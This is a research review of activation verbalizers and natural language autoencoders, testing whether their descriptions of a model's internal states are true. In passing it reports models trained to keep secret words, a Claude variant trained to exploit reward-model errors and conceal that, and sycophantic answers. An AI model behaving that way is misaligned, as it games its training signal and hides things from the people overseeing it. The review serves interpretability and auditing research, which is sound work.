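LIT and most oracle training need questions with known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short description. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces *ĥ*, its estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss,

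loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always answering with the average gives an error of 0.80 and the autoencoder's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Copies of the target produce nonsense when they first receive activations in this way, so both models need a warm start. Claude reads passages and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and the two models learn from these guesses. At this stage the FVE is 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require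 a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text in ordinary English.

### Taking the activations away

The simplest check is an input-only baseline, where a model answers the same questions from the original text, without activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to six sets of questions from earlier research on verbalizers. In one set, the text mentioned a country and the verbalizer had to name its currency. Others asked about an athlete's sport or the company behind a product.

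| Average accuracy | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text without activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched or beat both verbalizers on average. LIT did better on some sets, such as athletes' sports with Llama 3 (0.84 against 0.76). But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favoured LIT because it had been trained to give short answers.

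These scores don't show that the verbalizers didn't use the activations. LIT could get the country mentioned in the text only from them. But once it had identified the United States, it could supply "dollar" from its training, whether or not the target's activations represented currency. This is similar to how readers predict words in Goodman's guessing game.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which averaged 0.64 on the same questions, again matching LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to succeed on these questions just by recovering the text. That would be a kind of reading, but researchers would learn only what they could have learned from the input itself.

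### The invented-people test

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers can report information that only the target model contains. They invented people and trained target models, but not the verbalizers, on biographies and interviews about them. In one version, a person's name gave clues to the facts, as a Spanish name suggests a Spanish-speaking country. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and their attributes were fictitious.

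| Accuracy for country of origin, Llama 3 | Name hints at the answer | Shuffled | Fictitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Text without activations | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

LIT did well only when someone could guess the country from the name. The shuffled version is also a conflict test, because the name suggests one country and the target has learned another. When the verbalizer received this target's activations, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned.

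The facts may not have been in the activations, since a model that has just read someone's name doesn't need to retrieve that person's favourite food. Li and colleagues trained probes on a larger set of fictitious people, and the probes got only 18% to 38% of answers right, although each question had at most ten possible answers. The low scores may reflect missing information as well as poor reading. But a verbalizer that finds no information about a country shouldn't name one.

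Li and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the test. They trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the fictitious facts. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the target's knowledge. This is the clearest evidence that these verbalizers add facts of their own.

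Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version for activation oracles because the original data were not public. In the three open models they tested, an untrained verbalizer named the right attribute about 5% of the time, and a fully trained oracle about 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, although one with less varied training did about as well.

These scores are better than LIT's on the shuffled facts, but the data, target models and scoring all differed. The comparison with an untrained verbalizer also doesn't rule out that training taught the oracle to give short, common answers such as "football", some of which will be right for any group of people. Giving the oracle one person's activations and checking its answers against another person's facts would show how often such answers happen to be right.

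### Secret words

Better evidence for oracles comes from models trained to conceal something. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word such as "moon" or "gold" without ever saying it. They asked each model for its word, and it refused. They then gave the activations from that exchange to an oracle trained only on the original model, and asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

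The secret word was not in the text, so recovering the text could not produce it directly. Autoencoders' descriptions also included such words, at 14% to 27% of positions across twelve models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and described the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models.

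"Moon" is also a reasonable guess for a word game, so a tool might name it without reading the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) controls for this with activations from unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?" Arithmetic doesn't involve the secret word, so an oracle that still names it is probably guessing.

Oracles have done worse in some tests that hold the text constant. In 2026, researchers gave a model math problems, some of which lacked a necessary measurement, and collected neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning about both kinds, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave the oracle activations from these phrases and asked it whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of 54 cases. If the activations did reveal the missing measurement, the oracle did not detect it.

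Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that such tests can underestimate oracles, because some oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one task, detecting whether a model had given an answer to please the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the oracle ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time. The activations had influenced the oracle, but not enough to change its answer, just as blurred print can make "horse" more likely while the reader still says "house".

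Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle for each Taboo word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items met that threshold. Agreement is useful here because the word differs from model to model. Agreement would be misleading for an oracle that tends to repeat the same answers, such as one that kept answering "10" or "12" to arithmetic problems with different solutions.

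### Confabulation in natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's autoencoders often confabulate, producing fluent, specific claims that the evidence does not support. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one generated the claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the autoencoders' claims against the text. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details.

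Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right theme worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were noisy, so reconstruction is a poor test of any single claim. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

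All of these checks concern claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction provides even less support for claims about what the model is doing. They imagine describing a state as one that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may let the reconstructor identify the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or absent without affecting the score. They think the deletion results fit this view, because a false claim close to the theme still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right activation.

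Other researchers tested how accurate descriptions must be for reconstruction to work. They used Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write false descriptions, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then scored the trained autoencoders' claims against the text.

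| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The tool with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also improved the ordinary tool's reconstructions while making its claims less truthful.

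Part of the explanation is probably that Claude's false descriptions still quoted the end of the passage correctly. Descriptions usually finish with a paragraph about the last token, and a tool whose warm start used only those paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. If a description is accurate about the latest words, the rest can be wrong without lowering the FVE much. The false claims may also have varied with the subject of the text in ways that the reconstructor learned to use.

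Training did remove text that was no help. When the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small, older model and less data than Anthropic had. The Claude Opus 4.6 tool makes far more true claims, so these percentages don't apply to it. But the experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still achieve a high FVE.

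### Are these errors miscues?

Many of these errors look like the ones Goodman collected. The "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is the wrong source but belongs to the right subject, like "pony" read in place of "horse". The tool with the false start often got the last word right and invented the rest, like the child who read "train" as "toy". Each error shows that the reader had some of the evidence.

The analogy is weaker for checking. Goodman could compare what a child said with the page. Researchers can check a claim about the input text in the same way, but they have no text against which to check a claim that the target model intends to deceive someone. Goodman's reader also tests each guess, but an autoencoder's verbalizer writes its description without comparing it with the activation again. Training does compare the original activation with the one the reconstructor produces from the description,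 but this measures how close the two activations are, not whether the description is true.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a different human parallel, the choice-blindness experiments of Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005). Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A false report about a model's reasoning is more like this error than like a miscue, because the participants were wrong about the cause of a decision. The experimenters could detect the error only because they had recorded the original choice.

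Errors also have different consequences. Goodman could accept "pony", but a researcher deciding whether a model has deceived its users needs more than the right theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means.

### The case for verbalizers

Some of those hypotheses have passed demanding tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a message entirely in English. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began, and rarely to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian appeared before that word, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect a cause outside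 the conversation, faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

Editing a description can also change what a model does, as in the attempt to replace a planned "rabbit" with "mouse". In another experiment, Claude's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the instructions, then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit did not tell Claude to choose an odd number, so the steering did more than promote a word in the new description.

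Šekrst and Geld interpret this more cautiously. The edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the result shows that the altered state affects Claude's choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The test is also better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer, because the steering vector comes from the difference between two pieces of text that a researcher could have written by hand. The effect was also fragile and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

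Autoencoders have also helped in an auditing task. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The model learned about these errors from made-up documents describing an Oxford study. AI agents then had to find the cause of its odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an autoencoder could find it without access to the training data, but features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool, did not reliably help.

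However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the fictional study too. Li and colleagues warned about this situation, in which the verbalizer can supply the answer itself. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits of the altered model but not reward models, which suggests that the verbalizer was also using the activations. If its own knowledge had been enough, the choice of layer should have mattered less. An auditor may not care where a useful clue came from, but the source matters when the tool is used as evidence of what a model was thinking.

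Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or the native language of an essay writer. They gave Qwen either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations. Across 32 wordings of the questions, it was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. In Li's tests, by contrast, descriptions did not beat the input-only baseline.

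The descriptions evidently provided information that Qwen could not state when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a better reader could use. The verbalizer may also have drawn the conclusion itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those clues and report that the user is Irish, even though the target model never inferred it.

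Verbalizers have been less helpful in explaining behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods, including autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. They also found that longer training could make descriptions worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made descriptions more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors partly by being vaguer.

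### Automatic labels for features

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. They break each activation into a small number of features from a large dictionary, but the features have no names. To label one, researchers typically give a language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask for a description of what they have in common. They then test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

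The choice of passages affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The features still scored higher than those from other methods. A label such as "legal documents" may describe the strongest examples well but miss much of the other text that activates the feature.

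Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, the features' label scores and the autoencoders' reconstruction scores were similar to those from trained models.

The labels for the random models may have been correct. Even a random model produces different activations for different tokens, so a feature may respond mainly to "Tuesday", and a label describing this will predict when the feature is active. But the pattern comes from the text, and the label reveals nothing that the model has learned. A good score shows that the label describes when a feature is active, but not that the model uses the feature or that the feature represents anything more abstract than a word.

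### What a convincing test would include

Researchers can combine these checks to tell reading from guessing. The table shows the results to expect from a verbalizer that reports information in the target's activations and from one that relies on its own expectations.

| Control | If the verbalizer reads | If the verbalizer guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Give an equally capable model the text without the activations | The verbalizer does better | The two do about equally well |
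| Keep the question and swap in activations from another run | The answer changes to match the new run | The answer stays the same |
| Use a prompt to which the secret is irrelevant | The verbalizer does not name the secret | It names a likely secret anyway |
| Teach the target facts that contradict the verbalizer's expectations | It reports the new facts | It reports what it expected |
| Teach facts to the verbalizer but not to the target | It does not report them | It reports them |
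| Use activations from a random model | The score drops sharply | The score hardly changes |

The text-only model should get the whole passage, enough room to answer, and training in answering questions similar to the verbalizer's. Otherwise, the verbalizer may have an unfair advantage. When a verbalizer fails to report what the target has learned, a probe can help show whether the activations contained the information.

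Swapping activations is the most direct of these tests. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that changes the activation but keeps the list of possible answers fixed. The two runs should end in the same words, as in the test with missing measurements, so that the verbalizer cannot succeed by recovering the nearby text.

The other controls show only where a verbalizer's information came from. Researchers also need to score its claims one at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, because a description can be right about the subject and wrong about the model's reasoning. To test a claim that the model chose an answer because of a hint, they can remove the hint and check whether the answer changes. To test a claim that the model is relying on a particular internal state, they can suppress that state and check whether the output changes in the way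 the claim implies.
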